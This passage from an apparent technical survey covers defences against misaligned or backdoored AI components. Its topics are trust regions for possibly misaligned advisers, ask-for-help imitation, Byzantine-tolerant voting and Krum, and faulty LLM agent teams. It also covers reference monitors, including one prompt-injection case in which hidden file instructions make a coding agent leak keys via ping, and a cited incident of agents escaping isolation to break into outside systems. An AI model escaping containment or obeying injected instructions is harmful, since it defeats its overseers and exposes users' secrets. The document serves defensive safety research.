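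This doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, whose undetectable backdoors enter through the randomness of training or directly through the weights. A buyer who runs the training and lets the supplier do nothing but label the data therefore closes both channels. However, Kaneko's result requires labelled examples, and a defender who has never seen the trigger has none. The result also concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that one exists, so it is most useful after an incident.

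### An adviser who may be misaligned

Sometimes the suspect component only gives advice, and the learner keeps control of the action. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, ask how far such an agent should follow an adviser who is aligned with probability α. An aligned adviser honestly reports what it believes. A misaligned one can send any message, and the agent assumes that it sends the most harmful. (A designer who knew what the adviser wanted could assume less, as with opponents whose incentives are known.) The agent chooses the decision rule σ with the highest value of

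U(σ) = α · (payoff under honest reports) + (1 − α) · (payoff under the worst reports)

The best rule provably always has a trust region, a connected set of beliefs that the agent accepts as reported. If the adviser reports a belief outside the region, the agent acts as if it had heard the belief on the region's edge whose best action would do best if the report were true.

Suppose a robot approaches a bridge that is icy with probability 1/2. It sets a level of caution a between 0 and 1 and loses (a − ω)², where ω is 1 if the bridge is icy and 0 if it isn't. An honest adviser's reported probability of ice is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. By symmetry the trust region runs from some ℓ to 1 − ℓ, and a misaligned adviser reports a low number whenever it believes ice is more likely than not. Given a report below ℓ, the average true belief must equal ℓ:

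ℓ = [ α · ℓ · ℓ/2 + (1 − α) · ½ · ¾ ] / [ α · ℓ + (1 − α) · ½ ]

Honest reports below ℓ arrive with probability αℓ and average ℓ/2. False ones arrive with probability (1 − α)/2 and hide an average belief of 3/4. The solution is

ℓ = [ √((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α) ] / 2α

| Probability of alignment | Reports taken at face value | Worst-case loss with trust region | Worst-case loss if the robot believes everything |
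|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 0.250 | 0.458 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.247 | 0.400 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.225 | 0.283 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.188 | 0.196 |

A robot that ignores the adviser loses 0.25 on average. At 80% alignment, believing every report is worse than having no adviser, and clipping the reports to the range from 0.33 to 0.67 is better than either. If the adviser is honest, clipping raises the loss from 0.167 to 0.190, which seems a small increase.

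In every problem with two states, the robot should ignore the adviser completely if the probability that the adviser is aligned is 50% or less. With more states, the adviser can be useful at much lower probabilities. Suppose it knows which of four shelves holds a parcel and has a 30% chance of being aligned. Even if a misaligned adviser always names a wrong shelf, the parcel is on the named shelf 30% of the time and on each of the others about 23% of the time. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the threshold for ignoring the adviser lies between 1/N and 1/2 for N states.

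The middle course disappears when there are only two actions. Let the robot either cross the bridge or take a detour. Compared with the detour, crossing gains G on average from the trips where honest advice favours it, and loses L from the others. A robot that follows all advice is sure of αG − (1 − α)L. One that ignores it gets 0 by always taking the detour or G − L by always crossing. Following is therefore better only if

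α > max(G, L) / (G + L)

With G = 3 and L = 1, the robot should follow every recommendation if alignment is more than 75% likely and none otherwise.

The agent doesn't have to keep its rule secret, because the guarantee holds even if the adviser knows it. The weak point is that the model takes the probability α as known. Good behaviour in tests cannot establish α for an adviser that lies only when lying serves its goal. The designer has to estimate α from who built the adviser and how, and a range of plausible values is probably the best anyone can offer.

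### Imitation that asks when in doubt

A designer who distrusts purchased policies may prefer to imitate a trusted person. But many hypotheses fit the person's past behaviour equally well, and one of them may depart from it at the worst moment. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that deals with such hypotheses by asking for help. It begins with a list of candidate policies and a prior weight w(π) for each, and then repeats these steps:

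1. Rank the candidates by their current weight. Keep a leading set, made up of every candidate whose weight is at least a fraction τ of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it.
2. Take each action a with the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives it.
3. With the probability left over, ask the demonstrator to act instead.
4. After a question, multiply each candidate's weight by the probability it gave to the demonstrator's action, and rescale.

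The probability of asking after history h is thus

θ(h) = 1 − Σₐ min over leading π of π(a | h)

Suppose one leading candidate assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to going forward, turning left and stopping, and another assigns 0.6, 0 and 0.4. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, which are 0.6, 0 and 0.1, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 30% of the time. A treacherous candidate that copies the demonstrator perfectly until Friday keeps its weight until then. When it disagrees with the true policy on Friday, the imitator asks the demonstrator, and the answer lowers the candidate's weight.

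This works only while the true policy is in the leading set. If the true policy's prior weight is w, the chance that its weight ever falls below τ is at most τ/w, because the inverse of that weight does not rise on average when the demonstrator supplies the data. For w = 1/1,000 and a failure probability of 1%, the designer needs τ = 0.00001.

The main theorem limits the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout. A simplified version takes one line. While the true policy π_d is in the leading set, the imitator never takes an action by itself with more than the demonstrator's probability, and the demonstrator answers the questions. The total probability of action a is therefore at most

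π_d(a | h) + θ(h) π_d(a | h) = (1 + θ(h)) π_d(a | h)

If the imitator's probabilities of asking for help add up to at most Q over the run, no event is more than e^Q times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator. This covers accidents even if the imitator can't identify them. With Q = 5, an accident that has a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator has at most a one-in-6,700 chance under the imitator, plus the small chance that the imitator has ruled out the true policy.

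Cohen's group also prove that the questions eventually become rare. The expected sum of θ³ over an endless run is finite, and at most a constant times |A|/(τ³w), where |A| is the number of actions. The cube arises because the imitator learns only when it asks, and what it learns then depends on the square of the disagreement. With four actions and the values above, the expression exceeds 10¹⁸, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that questions become rare within a human lifetime. A finite sum of cubes also doesn't guarantee that Q is finite, so the protection can weaken over a very long run.

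The two standard objections are that the demonstrator's true policy has to be on the list, and that the exact calculation takes too much computation. Nobody can list the policies of a human being, so one reply to the first objection is to include every computer program and give shorter programs more weight. But a program of 1,000 bits would then have a prior weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and τ has to be smaller still, which makes the limit on questions too large to be useful. Including every program also makes the exact calculation infeasible. The usual reply to the second objection is to approximate the list with a handful of trained networks and ask the demonstrator when they disagree. This is practical, but networks trained in the same way may all make the same mistake, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

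### Delegating to a merely sane adviser

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) studies a learner that can outperform its adviser, which a learner that only imitates cannot be expected to do. It can do so because it observes rewards and uses the adviser mainly to avoid irreversible mistakes. The adviser only has to be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that causes a lasting loss of value, and that in every situation it gives some nearly optimal action a probability above ε.

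The learner has N hypotheses about the environment and the adviser, and drops any whose probability falls below a threshold δ. At regular intervals it draws one at random according to its current beliefs and plans as if that hypothesis were true. Broadly, it carries out a planned action only if the adviser might have taken that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates the step to the adviser.

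Regret, measured on a scale where the best possible value is at most 1, shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), so halving it takes a horizon 16 times as long. With five hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and γ = 1 − 10⁻⁸, the proof uses δ = 0.01, and the learner delegates at most about 4,200 steps on average out of an effective horizon of 100 million. In up to 4% of runs, the learner may drop the true hypothesis, and the limit on delegation doesn't apply to those runs.

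In both designs, the learner acts alone only where its hypotheses agree. Kosoy's learner approaches optimal performance, but it needs a reward signal and an environment with finitely many states. Cohen's imitator needs neither, though its demonstrator must be good at the task as well as safe. Both need the true hypothesis to be among those they consider. They also need an adviser who is available at any moment, which can't be guaranteed for a car on a motorway.

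Michael Cohen objected in a comment on Kosoy's post that the result seems to apply only to environments where the learner can always get back to any state, so that no mistake is permanent. The objection appears to rest on a step in the proof that discards states the learner could never reach from its starting point. That step keeps any trap the learner could fall into, so the theorem does seem to cover permanent mistakes.

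A further version of the theorem allows for "corrupt" states, in which neither the adviser nor the reward is reliable, but it assumes the adviser never leads the learner into one. This is a more serious limit because the adviser must already know how to avoid every catastrophe, which Kosoy concedes is unrealistic for human advisers.

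## Combining components when some of them fail

A designer who can't vouch for any single policy or adviser can use several for the same job and combine their outputs. How much this redundancy helps depends on why the components fail.

### What a majority vote buys

Suppose each component answers yes or no and is wrong on 10% of questions, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong when at least two of them are:

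3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Suppose one of three components is hostile and always votes for the wrong answer, while the other two are each right 90% of the time, independently. The majority is then wrong whenever either honest component errs, which has probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A single honest component would do better, with a failure rate of 0.1. Failure rates for larger groups can be calculated in the same way.

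| Components | None hostile | One hostile | Two hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | – |
| 3 | 2.8% | 19% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.2% | 27% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 8.1% |

A team of five components, one of them hostile, does worse than a team of three honest ones. If the larger team could identify the hostile component, as EIR-MAPPO's belief network is meant to do, it would do better by ignoring that component's vote.

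If a self-interested member has a reason to lie on 20% of questions and is otherwise as accurate as the others, a majority vote of three fails 0.2 × 19% + 0.8 × 2.8% = 6.0% of the time. The vote is more accurate than a single honest component as long as the member lies on fewer than 44% of questions. But this calculation weights every question equally, and the questions a member has a reason to lie about may be the ones where errors do the most harm.

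### Errors that the components share

The table treats honest errors as independent. Suppose instead that on a fraction c of questions all the components give the same answer because they learned the same thing, and that they err independently on the rest. A majority of three then fails with probability

0.1c + 0.028(1 − c)

For c = 0.5 this is 6.4%, and even a hundred components would fail on 5% of questions.

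An adversary looks for weaknesses that the components share. Three copies of KataGo voting on each move would presumably lose to the cyclic attack just as one does. A committee of different programs should help at first, since the same attacker rarely beat other Go programs without further training. But an attacker that can practise against the whole committee can search for a strategy that beats most of its members at once.

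The best measurements of shared errors come from language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models made errors independently and each was right 70% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 95% of the time. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

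It is unclear how much a designer gains by using models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models answering multiple-choice questions make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies models that judge which of two answers is better, and finds that judges from different developers are about as correlated as judges from the same one. Both findings may be right, because the tasks are different.

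*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve, and its preliminary analysis suggests that switching to a different architecture may not be enough to prevent this. Upgrading every model in a committee may therefore improve each one while making their votes less useful as a check on each other.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for every model, so even excellent forecasters would have correlated errors on events that nobody could foresee.

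Designers can allow for shared errors once they have measured them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes CorrFilter, which gives less weight to agreement among judges whose errors are correlated. The paper reports that no fixed rule it tested works best for every pattern of shared errors, so designers need to know which components fail together as well as how often.

### How many components agreement takes

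A system of 2f + 1 components can tolerate f Byzantine ones if a trusted program counts the votes and the honest components are never wrong. Without a trusted counter, more than 3f components are needed to reach agreement, unless they can sign their messages.

Counting messages shows where the 3 comes from. Suppose there are n components and messages may be slow. A component can't wait for more than n − f reports, because the f faulty members may never send any. The missing reports may nevertheless come from slow honest members, so up to f of the reports that did arrive may be false. At least n − 2f are honest, and they outnumber the false ones only if

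n − 2f > f, or n > 3f

The bound also holds when every message arrives on time, because faulty members can still send conflicting reports. If the messages also carry signatures that can't be forged, an honest majority is enough.

These theorems assume that honest components are correct, but trained policies are often wrong even when they are honest. Seven components with two hostile ones satisfy n > 3f, so the honest ones can agree on an answer. That answer can still be wrong, and the majority vote in the earlier table fails 8.1% of the time.

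### Krum and faulty sources of training data

Redundancy can also protect training. In distributed training, a central server sends the current parameters to n workers, and each worker uses its own sample of data to estimate the gradient, which shows how to change the parameters. The server usually averages these estimates and updates the parameters.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that one Byzantine worker can set this average to any value. Suppose four honest workers send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The fifth can make the average −1 by sending −9.1, which brings the sum to −5.

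Choosing the estimate closest to all the others stops a lone attacker but not two. One can send an enormous value that drags the average of all the estimates far away, and the other can send that average, which is always the point with the smallest total squared distance to the rest. Krum, the rule that Blanchard's group propose, therefore ignores distant estimates:

1. For each estimate, find the n − f − 2 other estimates closest to it.
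2. Add up the squared distances to them. This is the estimate's score.
3. Use the estimate with the lowest score.

In the example, n = 5 and f = 1, so each estimate's score depends on its two nearest neighbours. The estimate of 1.1 scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, the lowest of the five, while −9.1 scores about 200.

The proof requires n > 2f + 2, a reliable server, and honest workers that draw their data independently from the same source. The noise in honest estimates must also be small compared with the true gradient. For n = 5 and f = 1, it has to stay below about 24% of the gradient's length. The gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches an optimum, so the condition eventually fails unless the workers use more and more data per step. Reducing the noise tenfold takes 100 times as much data.

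The assumption of a common data source fits poorly with robots that learn from their own experience. If only one robot in a fleet has encountered a staircase, its gradient may look like an attack, and Krum may discard the fleet's only data about stairs.

Krum also assumes that each estimate is either honest or not. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) considers faults scattered across the estimates, so every worker may send a few corrupted values. It proves that no rule that selects one worker's whole estimate, as Krum does, can withstand such faults.

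Many practitioners prefer MultiKrum, which averages the m estimates with the lowest scores. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give the first proof that it is robust. They measure a rule F by its worst case over all sets of estimates and all choices of the honest group S:

κ* = max of ‖F − mean of S‖² / variance of S

For any rule, κ* is at least f/(n − 2f), and it can be finite only if n > 2f. With 20 workers of whom 4 are Byzantine, the bounds put κ* between 1.3 and 7.8 for Krum and between 1.3 and 4.4 for MultiKrum with m = 16. MultiKrum's output is therefore at most 2.1 standard deviations from the honest mean, and Krum's at most 2.8. MultiKrum has the better guarantee here, but because the ranges overlap, the bounds don't prove that it is more robust.

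### Members that deviate for gain

A Byzantine threshold counts selfish members and saboteurs alike as faulty. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues begin with coalitions that deviate only for gain. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can make any of its members better off by deviating together. A (k,t)-robust equilibrium also withstands up to t players who may do anything, for unknown reasons. A Nash equilibrium, in which no single player gains by deviating, is the case k = 1 and t = 0.

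The thresholds answer a practical question. Suppose robots from several companies need a schedule for a charging bay. A trusted scheduler, which game theorists call a mediator, could collect their battery levels and assign the slots. If the companies can't agree on one, the robots must achieve the same result by exchanging messages. *Computer Science and Game Theory*, a survey by Joseph Halpern, lists when this is possible:

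| Condition | Components for k = 1, t = 1 | Components for k = 2, t = 1 | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | 7 | 10 | None about the players' rewards |
| n > 2k + 3t | 6 | 8 | Known rewards, and a way to punish deviators |
| n > k + 3t | 5 | 6 | Cryptography and players with limited computing power; the result is approximate |

The first condition is the same as the Byzantine threshold for k + t faults, so knowing that some components are merely selfish does not by itself reduce the number needed. Knowing their rewards well enough to punish them does reduce it, as does cryptography. With k = 0, all three conditions become n > 3t.

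*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) derives limits of this kind from the limits on Byzantine agreement, which explains the resemblance. It also shows that even three players cannot, in general, replace a mediator within a fixed number of rounds. A designer who needs the schedule by a deadline may therefore need a scheduler that everyone trusts. The theory also assumes a strategy that is already robust when a mediator is present, and training a neural network doesn't ensure that.

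### Reliability amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how redundancy could work for policies that carry out long, open-ended tasks. He modeled each copy of a policy as an independent draw that is benign on every input with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε.

Delegation makes such a system more capable and less reliable. If a task has ten parts, each copy is bad with probability 1%, and one bad part spoils the whole, the task fails with probability

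1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

If each part is also split into ten, the failure rate is 63%. Reliability amplification is meant to reduce the failure probability ε again between rounds of delegation. Three copies discuss the decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves any number of the proposals, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals.

Two or more of the three copies are bad with probability about 3ε², or 0.03% for ε = 1%. Exactly one is bad about 3% of the time, and then everything depends on whether the two benign copies can recognise a good proposal. If r is the probability that the bad proposal wins in that case, the failure rate is roughly

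3εr + 3ε²

A group that chooses at random has r = 1/3 and fails about as often as a single copy. To offset a tenfold split, r has to be about 2%.

In ordinary redundant computing, correct copies produce identical answers, so a vote can screen out a faulty one. Copies of a learner may instead face a choice among 99 good answers and one bad one. If they choose at random and can't agree on which answers are good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. The copies also need a shared plan that any of them could carry out, because if the group adopts one copy's first step and that copy later fails, the others may not know how to continue. Redundancy also fails if the bad copy is much more intelligent than the others, since it can propose harm too subtle for them to notice.

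Readers of the proposal raised two objections that matter for trained policies. First, voting requires independent results, which three identical agents can't provide. Second, a policy may be very likely to fail on particular inputs, and voting then makes failure more likely. If each copy fails on some input 90% of the time, a majority of three fails 97% of the time. Christiano replied that his model requires a benign copy to be benign on all inputs, and that inputs on which most copies fail are a separate problem. The same reader then asked why a copy's failure would be all-or-nothing and unrelated to the input. This objection is strong for neural networks, because nearly all their known weaknesses, from the Go attacks to backdoors, depend on the input.

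*Voting checkers* are a simpler version of the idea that researchers have tested. In the scheme of Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, a language model writes an answer, several checkers vote on it, and the model tries again if too few approve. With six checkers, wrong answers to a maths problem under misleading pressure fell from 62% to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of a single answer. Leaks of a password fell from 22% to 3.2%. (The paper says that acceptance took four approvals, but its own formula matches the results only with three.)

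Watts and Sokol also estimate that achieving a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 to 160 times as much as an unchecked answer. The estimate extrapolates from 50 to 100 sampled answers per task and assumes that some good answer is more likely to be approved than any bad one. A sample of that size would probably miss a bad answer that occurs once in 10,000 tries and that every checker approves.

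### Inputs on which every copy fails

Christiano calls the separate problem security amplification. A policy is more secure the harder it is to find an input that makes it behave badly, and the aim is to build a much more secure policy.

His candidate method, meta-execution, never shows the whole input to any one copy of the policy. Suppose the policy fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. One copy reads a single word, another receives a description of how the words fit together, and each can question the others. An attacker who chooses the input must make the whole process present the phrase to a single copy, even though the copies vary their wording at random. Goldwasser's random queries to a suspect model rely on a similar idea.

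The method would work only if every important judgement could be broken into pieces that a copy can handle without seeing the rest. That is doubtful for a persuasive but false argument, because somebody eventually has to evaluate it. Christiano later added that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still considered the basic approach plausible. A commenter objected that the proposal amounts to building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy may not behave well.

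### Teams of language models with a bad member

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent in each of six existing systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or inserted errors into its messages. The tasks were programming, maths, translation and judging texts.

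| Team structure | How messages flow | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A supervisor compares the work of members who also talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat | All members talk to each other | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each member passes work to the next | 23.7% |

The ranking makes sense, since a supervisor can compare several answers and reject a bad one, while a chain passes it on. The sizes of the differences are less certain, because one linear and one flat system did only the programming task, where faults did the most harm, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks. The paper's conclusion also gives larger falls for the hierarchical structure, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault.

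Huang's group tried two remedies on the weaker structures. One instructed every member to challenge what the others sent, and the other added an Inspector to check and correct all messages. In a programming team with a linear structure, rewriting the coder's instructions reduced the success rate from 76.2% to 43.3%, and using both remedies together raised it to 75.0%. The Inspector was always honest, but a hostile one could alter every message. Huang's group also found that faults in members who assign work did more damage than faults in those who carry it out.

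Teams can also weight votes by confidence, which is dangerous when members report their own confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested such a method on teams of four strong models, two weaker ones and one adversary that always claimed full confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, with every member connected to every other, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% as the members conferred.

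In the paper's own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each member scores the answers it receives and ignores what the senders claim. It discards up to F of the answers that score below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. The network needs enough links that discarding F messages per member can't split it into isolated groups. In the same test, average accuracy stayed at 69.5%. The method limited the adversary's influence, but the majority's accuracy of 83.3% was no better than the 83% that the strong models averaged before conferring. With three rounds of discussion, the method takes 49 model calls, compared with one for a strong model alone.

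*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), which introduced the method based on reported confidence, claims that language-model teams can keep working when six of their seven members are malicious. This doesn't overturn the Byzantine threshold. If six of the seven can lie freely, their messages could look exactly like those of six honest members facing one liar, and no voting rule can distinguish the two cases. An honest model can ignore the other six if it can check the answer to a maths problem itself, but then the protection comes from that check rather than from the voting rule.

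Language models also have trouble simply reaching agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 models to settle on one of their starting numbers, with nothing at stake. Groups without malicious members succeeded in only 41.6% of runs. For the larger of the two models tested, not mentioning possible malicious members raised success from 59.1% to 75.4%. When malicious members were added, they mostly prevented agreement and rarely led the others to a bad number.

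Both models were small and from one family, so stronger models may well do better. But when every member is honest, a few lines of ordinary code can solve this task every time by having each member announce its number and then adopt the lowest. Designers should probably leave agreement to such code and use the models only for judgements that need them.

### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) extends this to safety in general. It argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, the way an operating system treats a program, and enforce the rules outside the model. A small trusted program, the reference monitor, checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect. The model has only the permissions its task requires, and the system tracks where sensitive data may go. The rules then apply whether a bad action comes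 from an attacker, a mistake or a backdoor.

Such a monitor can fail too, but it doesn't have to share the training data or blind spots of the models it supervises. In a small example from Huang's group, syntax errors did little harm to a programming team that ran its code through an ordinary compiler.

The protection is only as good as the rules and the program that enforces them. In one attack the paper analyses, a coding agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but not for "ping", a network test. Hidden instructions in a file made the agent use ping to leak secret keys. The monitor must also withstand the model itself. The paper cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and broke into systems at Hugging Face.

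The rules are hardest to write when the task is open-ended. A speed limiter can cap a warehouse robot's speed whatever the policy commands, but it can't detect whether the robot is carrying the right parcel.

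## Trade-offs between the protections

Protecting a policy can have three drawbacks. The policy may earn less reward when nothing goes wrong, training against one threat may leave it weaker against another, and preparing for more threats usually takes more training. The evidence for these drawbacks differs, so not all three can be treated as laws.

Protecting a learner often lowers its performance under normal conditions, but not always. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) credits Tsipras and colleagues with proving that this loss occurs for one simple kind of data. Adversarial training lowered an image classifier's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs by 13 percentage points, but Pinto's simulated robots mostly did better in calm conditions after training against an adversary.

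Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for the same kind of data, protection against one threat can rule out protection against another, and they measured a milder conflict on real images. For teams of reinforcement learners, there are only measurements, which show the weaker result that robustness to one disturbance often comes without robustness to another.

The protections often increase training time, from 3% extra for one method described below to about four times the usual time for BATPAL. No theorem covered here establishes a minimum increase that applies to every method.

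### One strong reading and many weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh's proof uses a distribution that is easy to picture as a robot's sensors. The robot has to decide whether a floor is safe (y = 1) or unsafe (y = −1), and it has d + 1 readings:

x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise

x₁, …, x_d = yη + noise, where η = α/√d and the noise has a standard deviation of 1

With p₀ = 0.9, α = 2 and d = 10,000, the reading x₀ is right 90% of the time. Each of the other readings averages only 0.02 in the right direction, so one alone is nearly useless. But their sum averages 200 in the right direction with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time.

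One attacker can shift every reading by up to 2η, or 0.04 (an ℓ∞ attack). The other can change the readings by a total of 2, which is enough to flip x₀ (an ℓ₁ attack).

| Rule | No attack | Small shift to every reading | Total change of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the strong reading | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Add up the weak readings | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The first two columns show the trade-off with nominal performance, since the rule that withstands the small shift is less accurate without an attack. The last two show the trade-off between threats. Tramèr and Boneh prove that the average of the two error rates is at least 1/2 for every possible rule, so no rule does better on average than ignoring the robot's sensors and always answering "safe".

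Suppose the floor is safe and the second attacker flips x₀. The strong reading is then "unsafe" 90% of the time, while the weak ones lean towards "safe" by 0.02. If the floor is instead unsafe and the first attacker raises every weak reading by 0.04, the readings have exactly the same distribution. The correct answers are opposite, so the error rates of any rule in the two cases add up to 1. The same holds with "safe" and "unsafe" exchanged, so the average error is 1/2.

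The result depends on the attackers' budgets. If the first attacker can shift readings by only 0.01, adding up the weak readings gives the right answer 84% of the time under that attack and 97.6% of the time under the other. A designer who overestimates an attacker's budget may therefore sacrifice one protection for another when the real threats don't require it.

A second theorem covers attackers who rotate or translate an image. In the model, they can hide the strong reading among the weak ones by moving it to any of N positions. The error averaged over this attack and the small shift is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N.

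### What classifiers lose in practice

The trade-off is less extreme on real data. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on CIFAR-10 against both kinds of attack, using two strategies. The "avg" strategy, which roughly corresponds to the expected-return target, trains on every attack for each image. The "max" strategy, which roughly corresponds to the maximin target, trains only on the attack that damages that image most. The scores below are for an attacker who picks the more harmful attack for each image.

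| Training | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Small shifts to all pixels only | 16.4% |
| Concentrated changes only | 53.1% |
| Both, "avg" | 59.4% |
| Both, "max" | 61.1% |
| Best possible without a trade-off | 66.2% |

The last row shows the specialised network's score on the harder attack. Training against both attacks therefore lowered the score by about 5 points, while training against only the wrong one lowered it by up to 50.

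The results were much worse on handwritten digits. Separate networks could resist each of three kinds of attack, but a network trained on all three classified only about half the attacked images correctly. Part of the failure was gradient masking, in which the network's gradients stop being useful to the attacks used in training, so the network looks robust until it is tested with an attack that doesn't need them.

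Attackers can also mix methods. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a weaker pixel attack with a smaller rotation, the accuracy of networks trained on both fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on digits. A team trained separately with broken motors and hostile players may be similarly unprepared for a hostile player who arrives just after a motor fails.

The conflicts are asymmetrical. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured how training on each of 21 attacks changes robustness to the others, starting from a network that already resisted small shifts. Further training on attacks that change pixels within a fixed limit helped against most "semantic" attacks, which resemble natural corruptions, but training on most semantic attacks weakened the network against pixel changes. The effects add up to −0.355, which is slightly harmful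 overall, but the total depends heavily on which attacks are included. The order and choice of attacks may therefore matter more than their number.

Training time also grows in proportion to the number of threat types, because both strategies need a separate attack for each type on every image. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) proposes a single attack that draws on all the types as it searches, which can find stronger combinations than separate attacks do.

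Tramèr and Boneh also mention a way to avoid part of the conflict. Rotated CIFAR-10 images have black corners, so a system could check for the corners and send each image to the network trained for the matching attack. This would give the best possible average accuracy, though not necessarily the best protection against an attacker who chooses the attack for each image. Some of the trade-off therefore exists only because the learner has no information about which threat it faces.

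### Random losses or hostile ones

A learner without this knowledge can sometimes do almost as well as one with it. The clearest results concern the multi-armed bandit, a decision problem with a single state. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of K options, called arms, and observes a loss between 0 and 1 for that arm only. An arm could be a supplier, a route or a trained policy.

In the stochastic version, each arm's losses have a fixed average, and Δᵢ is the gap between arm i's average and that of the best arm. In the adversarial version, an opponent can set the losses based on the learner's past choices. Pseudo-regret is the learner's expected total loss minus the expected total loss of the best single arm.

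A learner that knows the losses are random can keep its pseudo-regret to the order of

Σ (log T)/Δᵢ

where the sum runs over the arms that are not the best. Against an opponent, the best possible order is √(KT), which grows much faster with T. Standard algorithms for the first case can fail completely in the second. Standard algorithms for the second are safe in both but learn slowly when the losses are random.

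Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, achieve both rates with one algorithm that doesn't know which case it is in. It keeps an estimate L̂ᵢ of each arm's total loss. After playing an arm, it adds the observed loss divided by the probability of having played that arm, which makes up for the rounds in which the arm went unobserved. In round t, it plays arm i with probability

wᵢ = 4 / [ηₜ (L̂ᵢ − x)]², where ηₜ = 2/√t

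and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If losses are random, a worse arm falls behind by about Δᵢt, so its probability is roughly 1/(Δᵢ²t). Each play costs Δᵢ on average, and adding up Δᵢ/(Δᵢ²t) over T rounds gives about (log T)/Δᵢ, the best possible order. An arm's probability never reaches zero, so one that did badly early on can recover if the opponent changes tactics.

A refined version, with less noisy estimates of the losses, has these guarantees:

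Adversarial: 2√(KT) + 10K log T + 16

Stochastic: Σ (log T + 3)/Δᵢ + 28K log T + 1/Δ_min + √K + 32

Δ_min is the smallest gap. With five arms and gaps of 0.1, the limits after a million rounds are about 5,200 for adversarial losses and 2,700 for random ones. After 100 million rounds, they are about 45,700 and 3,500, so the advantage of random losses is modest at first and very large later. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) proves the same two rates, but its leading constants of 32 and 256 are too large to be much use for a million rounds.

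The leading term of the stochastic guarantee is within a factor of 2 of the theoretical minimum. In simulations with average losses near 0.5, the algorithm did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling, a standard method for random losses. In some adversarial simulations, Thompson sampling's regret grew almost in proportion to T.

A learner still loses some protection by not knowing whether it faces the stochastic or the adversarial case. Zimmert and Seldin cite a proof by Auer and Chiang that no algorithm with the best stochastic pseudo-regret can also have the best high-probability guarantee in the adversarial case, or the best expected regret against an opponent who adapts. Pseudo-regret is an easier standard because lucky runs can offset runs with large losses. A designer who worries about a single disastrous run therefore still faces a trade-off, though a smaller one than before. The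 stochastic guarantee also assumes a unique best arm, though Zimmert and Seldin's experiments suggest that only the proof needs this assumption.

### When only some of the data are corrupt

Most real data lie between the two extremes. In online advertising, most clicks are honest and a few come from fraudulent programs. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, model this with random rewards that an adversary can alter before the learner sees them. The total corruption is

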